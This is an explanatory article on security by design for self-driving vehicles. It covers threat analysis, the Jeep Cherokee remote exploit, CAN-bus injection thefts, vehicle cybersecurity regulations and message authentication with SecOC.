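# Security by design for autonomous vehicles: how cryptography, intrusion detection, adversarial hardening and fault tolerance work together

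## What must be protected in a self-driving vehicle, and what does security by design mean?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software monitors the surroundings and controls steering, speed and braking for at least part of a trip. The engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and from level 3 upwards the system takes over monitoring the road from the driver. Computer security matters more in a self-driving vehicle because a forged message or a misleading image can trigger a braking command within a fraction of a second, whereas in an ordinary car a person usually has a chance to catch a false reading before it does harm.

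Engineers defend self-driving vehicles with cryptography, intrusion detection, the hardening of machine-learning models, and fault tolerance, which developed largely separately. What happens inside the vehicle when it brakes helps explain the purpose of each.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Cameras record the scene as pixels. LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, and radar measures the speed of moving objects. Perception software, much of it neural networks, turns this data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. It usually relies on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. Meanwhile, localisation software compares satellite positioning, a stored map and the LiDAR points to work out where the vehicle is. Planning software uses the objects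 and the vehicle's position to predict where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and select a path and a speed, in this case a hard stop. Control software converts the plan into a specific deceleration and steering angle. It sends these values to the electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run a function such as braking or steering, and the brake ECU drives the actuator that slows the wheels.

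A conventional car has around a hundred ECUs, which broadcast short messages to one another on a shared line, the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer layout, in which a few "zonal" ECUs each serve one region of the car. In its braking example, the zonal ECU collects readings from nearby sensors and sends them over a fast in-vehicle Ethernet to a central computer, which calculates the braking force. The zonal ECU then translates the computer's command into signals for the actuator.

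In either layout, each stage largely uses the output of the stage before it without checking it. If the perception software reports a pedestrian, the planner has little information to check that report against, and the brake ECU has even less. An attacker may therefore be able to operate the brakes by compromising any point upstream of them.

The vehicle also has several external links. A telematics unit connects the central computer to the manufacturer's servers over the mobile network. Over-the-air updates use this connection. Parts suppliers write the new software, the manufacturer integrates it and uploads it to a server, and the vehicles download it. A robotaxi operator's servers assign trips and collect data. V2X radio carries messages between the vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. Many driverless services also employ remote assistants, people in an operations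 centre who advise the vehicle when its software cannot resolve a situation. Each of these links can change what the vehicle does, so they need protection as well as the brakes.

### Ways in

An attacker with physical access has the most options. Modern cars have a standard diagnostic port, used by mechanics, that gives some access to the internal networks. In *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, the FBI and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warned owners about third-party devices for this port, such as insurers' driving monitors. If such a device has its own mobile connection, a remote attacker may be able to reach a port that once required someone in the car. Attackers can also use serial ports under the bonnet. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, point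 out that someone who gets between a sensor and its computer at such a port can replace the sensor's feed altogether, and that an inspection of the car may miss the tampering. Sghaier and colleagues cite the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4 through its CAN bus. An attacker can also buy the same model and study it at leisure.

Attacks over a network begin at the mobile connection, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, V2X or the manufacturer's own servers. They are harder to start than a theft in a driveway, but they can spread to many vehicles because every vehicle running the same software has the same flaws. Sghaier and colleagues argue that the newer architecture makes this problem worse, because many functions share the same software layers and a flaw in one layer can compromise several of them together.

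Roadside attackers can use light, radio or paint to interfere with a vehicle without touching it or its networks. A laser aimed at a camera can blind it, a transmitter can imitate navigation satellites, and an altered road sign can cause a neural network to misclassify it. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) lists all of these attacks, along with LiDAR and radar spoofing, as risks that manufacturers should consider, and calls sensor manipulation an "emerging area of cybersecurity".

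### Designing security in

Security by design means deciding what a system must withstand before building it, and basing the architecture on that decision. In guidance written with US and foreign partner agencies, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes secure-by-design products as those that have security as a goal before development begins. The guidance pairs this with security by default, which means a product is safe to use out of the box. Together, the two practices shift much of the burden of security from customers to manufacturers and reduce the harm to customers who are slow to install patches.

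The alternative to security by design is to ship the product, wait for someone to find a flaw and then repair it. Every manufacturer has to do some of this, because no design is free of mistakes. But a patch can only change software, and missing hardware, such as a gateway between two networks or a secure chip for storing keys, is hard to add to a car already on the road.

A related principle, defence in depth, is to arrange several different defences so that an attack must defeat more than one. NHTSA recommends a layered approach that "assumes some vehicle systems could be compromised". It aims to make a successful attack less likely and to limit what the attacker gains if one succeeds.

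Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, argued that for vehicles the design principle was "poorly understood and rarely practiced". Their complaint was partly about research. Most studies, they wrote, took one component, demonstrated an attack on it and proposed a countermeasure. Such lists mislead because a mechanism that looks insecure in isolation may be acceptable behind other controls, and because the seriousness of a weakness depends on which attacker one has in mind. They proposed to start from the other end, in five steps:

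1. Identify the security objectives.
2. Assess the value and sensitivity of what needs protection.
3. Set a security policy.
4. Estimate the adversary's capabilities.
5. Design controls in proportion to the risk.

For a vehicle, the objectives in the first step come from safety: braking, steering and collision avoidance must keep working under attack.

They then divided the vehicle and its surroundings into three layers. The core is everything inside the physical body of the car. The gateway layer is the car's connections to the outside, where access controls limit what may enter. The infrastructure layer is other vehicles, road equipment and servers, some trustworthy and some not. Each boundary between layers is a security perimeter, and a breach of one need not compromise the whole vehicle. For example, if the wireless equipment is behind a secure gateway, an intruder may take over the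 radio and still have no path to the brakes.

Chattopadhyay and Lam's decision to exclude sensor spoofing from their threats has aged badly, because a laser or a false satellite signal can deceive a sensor without any physical contact with the car. Their scheme places the sensors inside the core, so they reasoned that an attacker would have to tamper with the car physically, which they considered vandalism, like smashing the rear camera. They are not entirely consistent about this exclusion, since they also list the integrity of sensor data among their objectives and ask for a way to detect false GPS signals.

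Higgins and colleagues take the opposite and more convincing view that attacks on the physical layer can bypass encryption and authentication altogether, because they act before either is applied. For example, suppose a camera encrypts and authenticates every frame it sends. If someone projects a false image onto the road, the camera records that image and protects it on its way to the central computer. Every cryptographic check succeeds, but the vehicle still responds to something that is not there.

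Their main remedy is to check one sensor's measurements against another's. This works as long as the attacker controls only one of them. An attacker who knows how the measurements relate can make the false readings agree, though this usually means deceiving several sensors at once. They also describe attacks that combine layers, such as sending false GPS signals and altering a neighbouring vehicle's messages to confirm the false position. Their short overview includes no experiments, so it shows that such attacks are possible in principle but not how often they would succeed on a moving car.

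### Faults and attacks

SAE's cybersecurity guidebook J3061, as Chattopadhyay and Lam summarise it, distinguishes system safety, which deals with faults and accidents, from cybersecurity, which deals with purposeful attacks. It adds that every safety-critical system is also critical for cybersecurity, but the reverse is not true. For example, a leak of the owner's travel history is a security failure that need not endanger anyone on the road.

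The difference shows up in the arithmetic. For two components A and B, the chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance that B fails given that A has failed. If each component fails in one hour out of ten thousand and the failures are independent, P(B | A) is just P(B), and both fail together in one hour out of a hundred million. This is why a backup is worth its price. An attacker who has found a flaw in A will try it on B. If B runs the same software, P(B | A) is close to 1 and the backup adds almost nothing. P(A) loses its meaning too, because the failure comes when the attacker wants it, perhaps at the worst moment, and comes again as often as the attacker likes. Random faults have a rate that engineers can measure on a test bench. Attacks have a cost, and that cost tends to fall once somebody publishes the method.

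### Four defences

Cryptography lets a receiver check who sent a message. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Digital signatures do a similar job with a pair of keys. The manufacturer signs an update with a private key, and any vehicle can check the signature with the matching public key. Encryption is a separate tool that hides the content from outsiders. None of these methods establishes that the content is true, and anyone who steals the secret key can produce valid tags.

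An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors traffic or behaviour for signs of an attack and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. If an ECU that has always sent its speed reading a hundred times a second appears to start sending it two hundred times a second, something is wrong, even if the messages carry valid authentication tags. An IDS can therefore catch an intruder who has got past the cryptography. Its weakness is its false positive rate, the share of normal samples it wrongly reports as attacks. On a network carrying a thousand messages a second, a detector that classifies each message separately and wrongly flags one normal message in a thousand raises about one false alarm a second.

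Neither of these defences would react if a few stickers on a stop sign made the neural network misread it, because the camera is genuine and the traffic on the vehicle's network is ordinary. An input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it is called an adversarial example. Adversarial hardening means training or certifying the model, or filtering its inputs, so that altered inputs mislead it less often. People who work on hardening ask whether an attacker can fool the model and how large a change to the input that takes.

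Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working safely after a component has failed. A fail-safe machine shuts down when something fails, which works for a lift but not for a car in the fast lane. Designers of self-driving vehicles therefore aim for fail-operational systems, with enough spare braking, steering, power and computing to drive on until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a sensible place. Stopping can also help an attacker. Higgins and colleagues note that a vehicle that halts when someone blinds its camera is then exposed to theft.

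### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

The best-documented case of a vehicle without enough of these layers is the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It was not self-driving, but it had adaptive cruise control, automatic braking, lane keeping and a parking assistant, so software could already control its brakes and steering. In 2010 and 2011, university researchers had shown that forged CAN messages could affect a car's engine and brakes and that an attacker could deliver them remotely, but they did not name the car or publish the details. When the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek later repeated such attacks on a Ford and a Toyota through a direct connection, the industry replied that its real concern was remote attack. The pair then compared the network layouts of many models on paper and picked the Jeep as one of the most promising targets. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*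 (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the attack that followed, which can be read as a chain of steps that each depended on a missing defence.

The first step of the attack was to reach the car. The head unit, the touchscreen computer that runs the radio and navigation, was connected to the Sprint mobile network. One of its services, meant for communication between the unit's own programs, also accepted connections from outside. According to the manufacturer's chronology (FCA US, 2015), the service's port had been left open unintentionally, and the radio's firewall was wide open by default. An attacker could therefore reach the car from anywhere on Sprint's national network. The car lacked a perimeter that was closed by default, and the remedy addressed this step most thoroughly. Sprint blocked the port across its network on 23 July 2015, and the software update closed it in the car and set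 the firewall to refuse access unless a rule allowed it.

The next step was to take control of the head unit. The exposed service required no credentials and included a function for running arbitrary commands. Authentication would have stopped an outsider here, as would the ordinary precaution of not letting a navigation service run such commands. The update blocked outside access to the service. When Valasek and Miller scanned an updated car, it no longer accepted incoming connections, but they did not examine the patch further.

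The head unit's main processor could not send arbitrary CAN messages, because a second chip handled the CAN traffic and let it choose only from a fixed set. The researchers needed several weeks of analysis to get past this barrier. They succeeded because the chip accepted new firmware without checking a digital signature, so they could install a modified version that relayed any message they chose. Signed firmware was the missing layer of protection, though it might not have been enough, since they also noticed what appeared to be exploitable errors in the chip's original code. The chronology from FCA US lists no change at this step.

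An attacker could get from the chip to the brakes because the head unit sat on both of the Jeep's CAN buses and no separate network shielded the safety-critical ECUs. The Jeep lacked segmentation, which the gateway provides in Chattopadhyay and Lam's scheme. Segmentation was available at the time. Harman, which made the Jeep's head unit, also supplied Audi, and CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reports that Audi told the regulator its online services ran on a separate hardware module and a gateway divided the vehicle's networks. A software update could hardly give the Jeep the same layout.

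The attack ended at the ECUs, which acted on the forged messages because nothing in a CAN message proved who had sent it. According to a summary by the FBI and NHTSA, the researchers could stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the wheel at 5 to 10 miles per hour, and could work the locks, turn signals and tachometer at any speed. The restriction to low speeds was a partial defence, since most ECUs ignore diagnostic commands, which normally come from a mechanic's tool, once the car is moving at speed. Diagnostic traffic in a car that is being driven is also the kind of irregularity an IDS is designed to detect.

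The Jeep's fault handling also caused the researchers some trouble. When its brake ECU received forged commands to brake alongside genuine commands not to, it switched off collision prevention, which was a sensible response to a malfunction. The parking assistant likewise shut down when it received conflicting messages. To control the steering, the researchers first silenced the genuine parking module so that no conflict arose, which a random fault would never have done.

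NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's inquiry, found that the measures by Sprint and FCA appeared to have removed the flaws through which a remote attacker might affect vehicle control. Owners and the company had submitted 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of them after a magazine described the experiment, and the regulator confirmed none. But the published measures dealt with the first steps of the attack. An attacker who found another way into the head unit would have found much the same systems behind it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) called updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity" and urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications.

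The timing is a stronger argument against relying on patches than the technical details are. FCA US learned of the open port in January 2014, from a third-party penetration test that it had commissioned or at least received. It fixed newly built vehicles that July. Owners of cars already sold got no fix until July 2015, a year and a half after the discovery, and then had to install the update from a USB stick or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 537,305 of about 1.42 million vehicles, or 38 per cent, by the first report in October 2015. The figure passed two thirds in the January 2016 report and reached nearly 99 per cent in July 2017. In the meantime, Sprint's block protected unrepaired vehicles from long-range attack, but only because this flaw happened to lie behind a port that one carrier could close.

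## How do designers decide which threats to defend against, and what does the law require?

A manufacturer cannot protect every part of a vehicle against every attacker, so it needs a way to compare risks before it can take Chattopadhyay and Lam's last step, applying controls in proportion to the risk. The industry usually does this with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard that SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2021. The results also influence what regulators test, so if designers rate a threat too low, regulators may miss it too.

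### From asset to treatment

Two threats show how the procedure works. In the first, an intruder enters through the vehicle's mobile connection and sends forged brake commands, as Valasek and Miller did with the Jeep. In the second, someone sticks tape on a stop sign so that the perception software misreads it.

Designers first list the assets, meaning anything whose compromise could cause harm, and note whether each needs confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the remote takeover, the assets include the software in the telematics unit and the messages to the brakes, and both need integrity. The stop sign is harder to fit into this method because it does not belong to the vehicle. The nearest assets are the camera's images and the perception software's output. In the University of Michigan-Dearborn dissertation *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*,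 Ghosh (2024) uses this approach in a TARA of a camera-based object classifier, with seven assets that range from the camera's view to the classification code.

Designers next write damage scenarios, which describe harmful consequences for road users. They rate each scenario's impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. The criteria derive from ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions (*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, 2026). Either threat could kill someone at a junction, so both rate severe for safety.

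Designers then write threat scenarios describing how an attacker could cause the damage, here by forging brake messages or tampering with what the camera sees. They trace the possible attack paths for each scenario. The Jeep's path ran from the mobile network through an exposed service and unsigned firmware to the CAN bus, while the path through the stop sign has only one step.

Each path gets a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. The standard does not prescribe a rating method, but an annex gives three examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines them in depth. The most detailed method adds up points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

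The takeover scores in the table below are illustrative and loosely follow the Jeep attack. The sign scores follow Ghosh, who judges that a layman can tape a sign within a day without special equipment.

| Factor (range of points) | Remote takeover, first attacker | Remote takeover, after publication | Tape on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (0–19) | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a day: 0 |
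| Expertise (0–8) | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item (0–11) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity (0–10) | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment (0–9) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 23, low | 4, high | 0, high |
| Risk value if impact is severe | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If several paths lead to the same threat, designers can keep the highest feasibility among them. They then combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. Ghosh uses the formula

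R = 1 + I × F,

where the impact I is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 from negligible to severe, and the feasibility F takes the same four values from very low to high. The stop sign therefore gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The takeover gets 3 for the first attacker and 5 for anyone who follows the published method. Breier and Hou describe the same jump for attacks on hardware. Elapsed time includes the time needed to discover the flaw, so a publication can change the rating overnight although the vehicle is the same.

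Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat the risk. It could avoid the takeover by removing the remote function, reduce the risk with authentication and a gateway, share it with a supplier, or retain it and record the reason. For attacks on the camera's view, Ghosh suggests reducing the risk with a more robust model.

### A scale made for software intrusion

The arithmetic behind the stop sign's risk value of 5 fits the threat poorly, even though the value itself looks reasonable. The point scale comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of information technology products, and it measures the attacker's effort. Effort is a fair guide to the danger of a software intrusion, since an exploit that works once will normally work again. Putting tape on a sign takes very little effort, but whether a car then misreads the sign depends on the pattern, the distance, the light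 and the particular neural network. The scale doesn't account for the chance that a completed attack fails.

The score also depends on which attacker the designers assume. Sticking random tape on a sign takes minutes. Designing a pattern that reliably makes one manufacturer's network read a stop sign as a speed limit might take an expert (6 points), a month (4) and confidential knowledge of the model (7), for a total of 17 points and a medium rating. Once somebody shares the pattern, the score falls towards zero.

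The other two example methods do worse. One rates feasibility by the attacker's position alone: high for an attack over a network, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for physical access. The other borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

The four variables stand for the attack vector, its complexity, the privileges it requires and the user's involvement. For physical access V is 0.20, and Breier and Hou calculate that E then cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 is rated very low, so every physical attack gets that rating, however weak the component is. A person taping a sign is neither connected to the car nor touching it, so none of the attack-vector categories really applies. If designers classify the attack as physical access anyway, a severe impact yields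 a risk value of only 2 in the standard's example matrix, whereas another method gives the same attack a 5.

Published ratings disagree too. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate the feasibility of putting a sticker on a vehicle to make a neural network misread the road as empty. They rate it medium because the attacker must be physically close, whereas Ghosh gives tape on a sign no points for access. A parked car may be harder to approach unnoticed than a road sign, but for signs Ghosh's rating seems more accurate.

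Even for ordinary electronics, industry authors cited by Breier and Hou found the scale's results inconsistent and said that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Breier and Hou calculated ratings for one hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a chip's check of its software, and got all four ratings, depending on the attacker's knowledge and access. They also cite earlier work on driving models, co-written by Breier, which concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

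### Ghosh's robustness factor

To fix this, Ghosh adds a sixth factor, the robustness of the AI model. A model that performs well on normal, abnormal and adversarial inputs earns more points, and the attack is rated less feasible. The revised totals fall into three bands: 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18.

The dissertation applies this method to three cases. In the first, an attacker uses printed posters against a system that reads speed-limit signs, and a defence keeps the system's accuracy at 80 to 90 per cent. The case gets 3 points for robustness and 17 in total, which means low feasibility. In the second, a patch on the back of a truck is used against an object detector. The defences score 0.5 to 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, so the case gets only 2 points for robustness. Its total of 9 means moderate feasibility. The third case is a traffic-cone detector that scores 65.8 per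 cent in abnormal scenes and is assumed to have no defence against adversarial ones. It gets 1 point for robustness and 8 in total, and Ghosh rates the feasibility as high.

The ordering makes sense, but the new factor, robustness, contributes little to it. Robustness accounts for only one of the eight points between the first two cases, and the other seven come from a quicker attack with simpler equipment. Ghosh argues that a weak model makes an attack quick and cheap, which is plausible, but the cases can't confirm this because they involve different attacks on different tasks. The third case's 8 points should also be rated moderate, not high, under the dissertation's own bands. Ghosh acknowledges that no standard measure of robustness exists, so an analyst must use judgement to convert accuracy figures into points. The strength of the model belongs in the rating, but these numbers are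 too rough to settle a design decision.

Ghosh's second change, which may be more useful, is to divide the risk value by 1 + M. M is the sum of two scores, each from 0 to 2, for how well the vehicle can detect an attack and how well it can control the consequences. If both scores are 2, a risk of 5 falls to 1. An intrusion detector or a safe fallback therefore lowers the calculated risk, even though neither stops anyone from putting tape on a sign.

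### Four standards and the gap between them

Part of the difficulty is that the car industry has divided its dangers among several standards.

- ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a brake ECU that crashes. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and whether a driver could control it.
- ISO 21448 covers limits of the intended function, where nothing has broken but the design cannot cope. A camera blinded by a low sun is an example.
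- ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard.

An adversarial sign partly fits all four but does not fall neatly under any. The camera and software work as built, so there is no fault in the usual sense. The misreading exposes a limit of the function, but someone chose the input to exploit it. It is an attack, yet nobody has broken into the electronics. Pavlitska and colleagues find that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance on machine-learning risks, including robustness testing and redundancy, but that safety or security analysis alone does not fully address neural network failures. They propose running the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and the TARA side by side on the same system. Their hazard analysis gives crafted inputs the worst rating for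 control, because a vehicle at level 4 or above has no driver to take over.

Ghosh attributes part of the gap to the habit of starting the analysis from electronic assets. An alternative method, STPA-Sec, starts from unacceptable losses and works back through the interactions between the vehicle and its surroundings. This brings tape, paint and projected images into the analysis as possible causes of a wrong classification. STPA-Sec does not rate risks, so Ghosh combines it with the risk rating in ISO/SAE 21434.

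### The rules in late 2026

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under this rule, a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, showing that it has a cyber security management system. Such a system consists of processes for identifying risks, testing vehicles, monitoring them on the road and responding to attacks. The manufacturer also needs approval for each vehicle type. To get it, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", put proportionate mitigations in place and test them. The UK's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that these requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software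 updates and the systems for managing them.

According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the automotive security company VicOne, Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Some resemble those in the Jeep attack, such as unneeded open internet ports, malicious CAN messages and ways around the separation between networks. The list also includes false satellite signals and interference with sensors. It is less clear whether the regulation covers the taped sign, because it defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a road sign is neither. But the assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could reasonably insist on including the sign.

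Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 in the EU in 2024 because their older electronics did not meet the requirements of Regulation 155 and upgrading them so late in their production was not worthwhile. If a manufacturer could not have developed an older type under a certified system, the regulation lets it show instead that it adequately considered cybersecurity at the time. The withdrawals are evidence that the rule makes outdated architectures expensive to keep, but not that the replacements resist attack better.

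Regulation 155 is not specific to self-driving vehicles. The first global UN rules for automated driving systems followed in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require an audited safety management system, continuous monitoring, a data recorder and driving at least as good as a competent human's. The UN forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements with partly different members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

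The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out the EU's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, *GB 44495-2024* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), took effect on 1 January 2026. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* lists two companion standards with the same start date, one for software updates and one for recording automated-driving data. IGARR's *China* (2025) reports that the certification authority added GB 44495 to the standards for compulsory product certification in November 2025.

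In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without type approval. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity best practices are voluntary, although the agency can pursue a recall over a safety defect. The most concrete federal requirement concerns suppliers. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars passenger vehicles with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule is meant to keep foreign governments from gaining access through a supplier, but it sets no standard for how well the permitted software must resist attack.

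### Certified processes and tested vehicles

Critics of Regulation 155 object that certifying a management process does not show that a vehicle resists attack. The regulation's text partly supports this objection. The approval authority must test a vehicle of each type, but it does so to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The manufacturer itself must test whether those measures work.

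The authority also tests only a sample, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high, so flaws in the feasibility scale affect which risks it tests. If a team classifies a debug port as requiring physical access, the port gets a low risk value and the authority is less likely to test it. Yet Breier and Hou found that seven of ten published attacks on automotive components involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

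Strictness may also vary between authorities. Before granting its first approval, each authority must share its methods and minimum performance levels with the others, which can comment on them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal that would require the same authority to issue both the certificate and the type approval. In September, a UN working group was still reviewing proposals on such arrangements.

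The reply to the critics is that fixed technical lists quickly become outdated. A list of tests written at the time of the Jeep attack would probably have covered open ports and unsigned firmware but not stickers that fool a neural network, and a manufacturer could have passed those tests and done nothing more. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring for new threats and to confirm at least once a year that its mitigations still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's response is inadequate. Even the clause on cryptography refers to "consensus standards" rather than a specific algorithm, so the requirement can change as cryptography does.

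The UN rules for automated driving rely still more on process. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they depend more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but declined, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), to treat them as the "definitive validation of this technology".

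Breier and Hou offer a way to join the two approaches, at least for hardware. For each hardware step in an attack path, designers would decide whether they can simply argue that the component resists it, or must document the resistance or demonstrate it in a test. They would not count the component as resistant until they had the required evidence. The list of threats would stay open, but the manufacturer would have to prove its defences where a failure would matter most. For a perception model, the same rule would mean assuming that tape on a road sign can fool it until tests with altered signs show otherwise.

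## What can cryptography guarantee inside the vehicle?

Cryptography can let an ECU check that a message came from a device holding the right secret key, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a recording of an earlier message. The original CAN bus provides none of these checks, which is why forged commands could work the Jeep's brakes. Adding them is awkward because Bosch designed CAN in the 1980s for short messages on an isolated network, and any protection has to fit into a message's limited space.

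### A bus without sender addresses

Every ECU on a CAN bus connects to the same two wires and receives every message. The voltage difference between the wires represents the bits. If one ECU sends a 0 while another sends a 1, every device on the bus reads a 0.

This rule determines which message goes first when two ECUs start sending at once. Each message begins with an identifier, 11 bits long in the standard format, followed by up to 64 bits of data. Suppose the brake ECU starts sending a message with identifier 00010100000 just as the radio starts one with 01100000000. Both send 0 as the first bit. At the second bit, the radio sends a 1 but reads a 0 from the wires, so it stops and waits while the brake message continues undamaged. Lower identifiers therefore have priority, and a collision with a less urgent message never delays an urgent one.

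A CAN message has an identifier that describes its content, such as "wheel speed", but no field for the sender. Normally only one ECU transmits each identifier, as Serag, Tang and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security. This is only a convention among the car's designers, and the hardware transmits whatever identifier the software gives it. Any device on the bus can therefore send messages that appear to come from another. This is called a masquerade attack, and a receiver on a plain CAN bus can't tell it from normal traffic by looking at the message.

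Car thieves already send forged messages over the CAN bus. In April 2022 the security specialist Ian Tabor found that someone had pulled apart the headlight of his Toyota RAV4, and a couple of days later the car was stolen. According to an investigation by his friend Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Yes, You CAN Steal This Car* (2023), the thieves had reached the CAN bus through the headlamp wiring and sent messages that made the other ECUs release the car. *Gone in a Minute or So* reports that they used a device built into a Bluetooth speaker and sold on the black market, and that such a theft takes only a few minutes. According to the vulnerability record in Vulners' *Rav4 firmware*, the 2021 RAV4 automatically trusts messages from other ECUs, including a forged message that the key is valid.

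These thefts, known as CAN injection, matter for self-driving vehicles because the thieves got in through a wire that ran to the outside of the car, without needing a software flaw or the mobile network. As a stopgap, Tindell proposed a software update that disables keyless unlocking whenever the bus has shown recent errors, since the thieves' device causes many of them. The lasting remedy is to make the ECUs check where a message came from.

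### Authenticating a message

The usual method is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a specification from AUTOSAR, the car industry's partnership for common software standards. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) mainly assumes message authentication codes. For one CAN message, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores the same secret key, usually 128 bits long, in the sending ECU and in every ECU that must check the message.
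2. The sender joins together a 16-bit number for the type of message, the data itself and the full value of a counter that rises with every message.
3. It feeds these and the key into an algorithm, CMAC with the AES cipher, which produces a 128-bit tag. It keeps only the first 24 bits or so.
4. It transmits the data, the last few bits of the counter and the shortened tag.
5. The receiver works out the full counter from its own copy and the bits it received, computes the tag again and compares. If the tags differ, it can try the next plausible counter value. After a set number of failures it discards the message.

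The counter prevents replay. If a thief records a genuine message and sends it again a minute later, its tag no longer matches the current counter value. The counter must therefore never repeat a value under the same key. In AUTOSAR's profile for CAN, the counter is 64 bits long, each message carries only its last 4 bits, and a master ECU keeps the other ECUs synchronised.

A full 128-bit tag would be twice the size of a 64-bit payload, and even a shortened tag takes up much of the message. The 24-bit tag that AUTOSAR suggests leaves 40 bits for data. One AUTOSAR profile also sends 8 bits of the counter, which leaves 32. The CAN profile uses a 28-bit tag and 4 bits of the counter, which also leaves 32. If the data doesn't fit, the sender can put the tag in a separate message, but this doubles the number of messages on a bus that may already be busy.

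### How long a short tag holds out

A 24-bit tag has 2^24 possible values, or 16,777,216. An attacker without the key who sends one guess every 10 milliseconds makes 100 guesses a second, and

16,777,216 ÷ 100 = 167,772 seconds, or about 47 hours.

An attacker would need about 47 hours on average for one success, because the counter keeps changing the correct tag. The attacker learns nothing from a failed guess, so each new guess has the same 1 in 16.8 million chance, and the chance of a success in the first hour is about 2 per cent. If the correct tag stayed the same, the attacker could rule out each wrong value and would succeed within 47 hours, and in about 23 on average.

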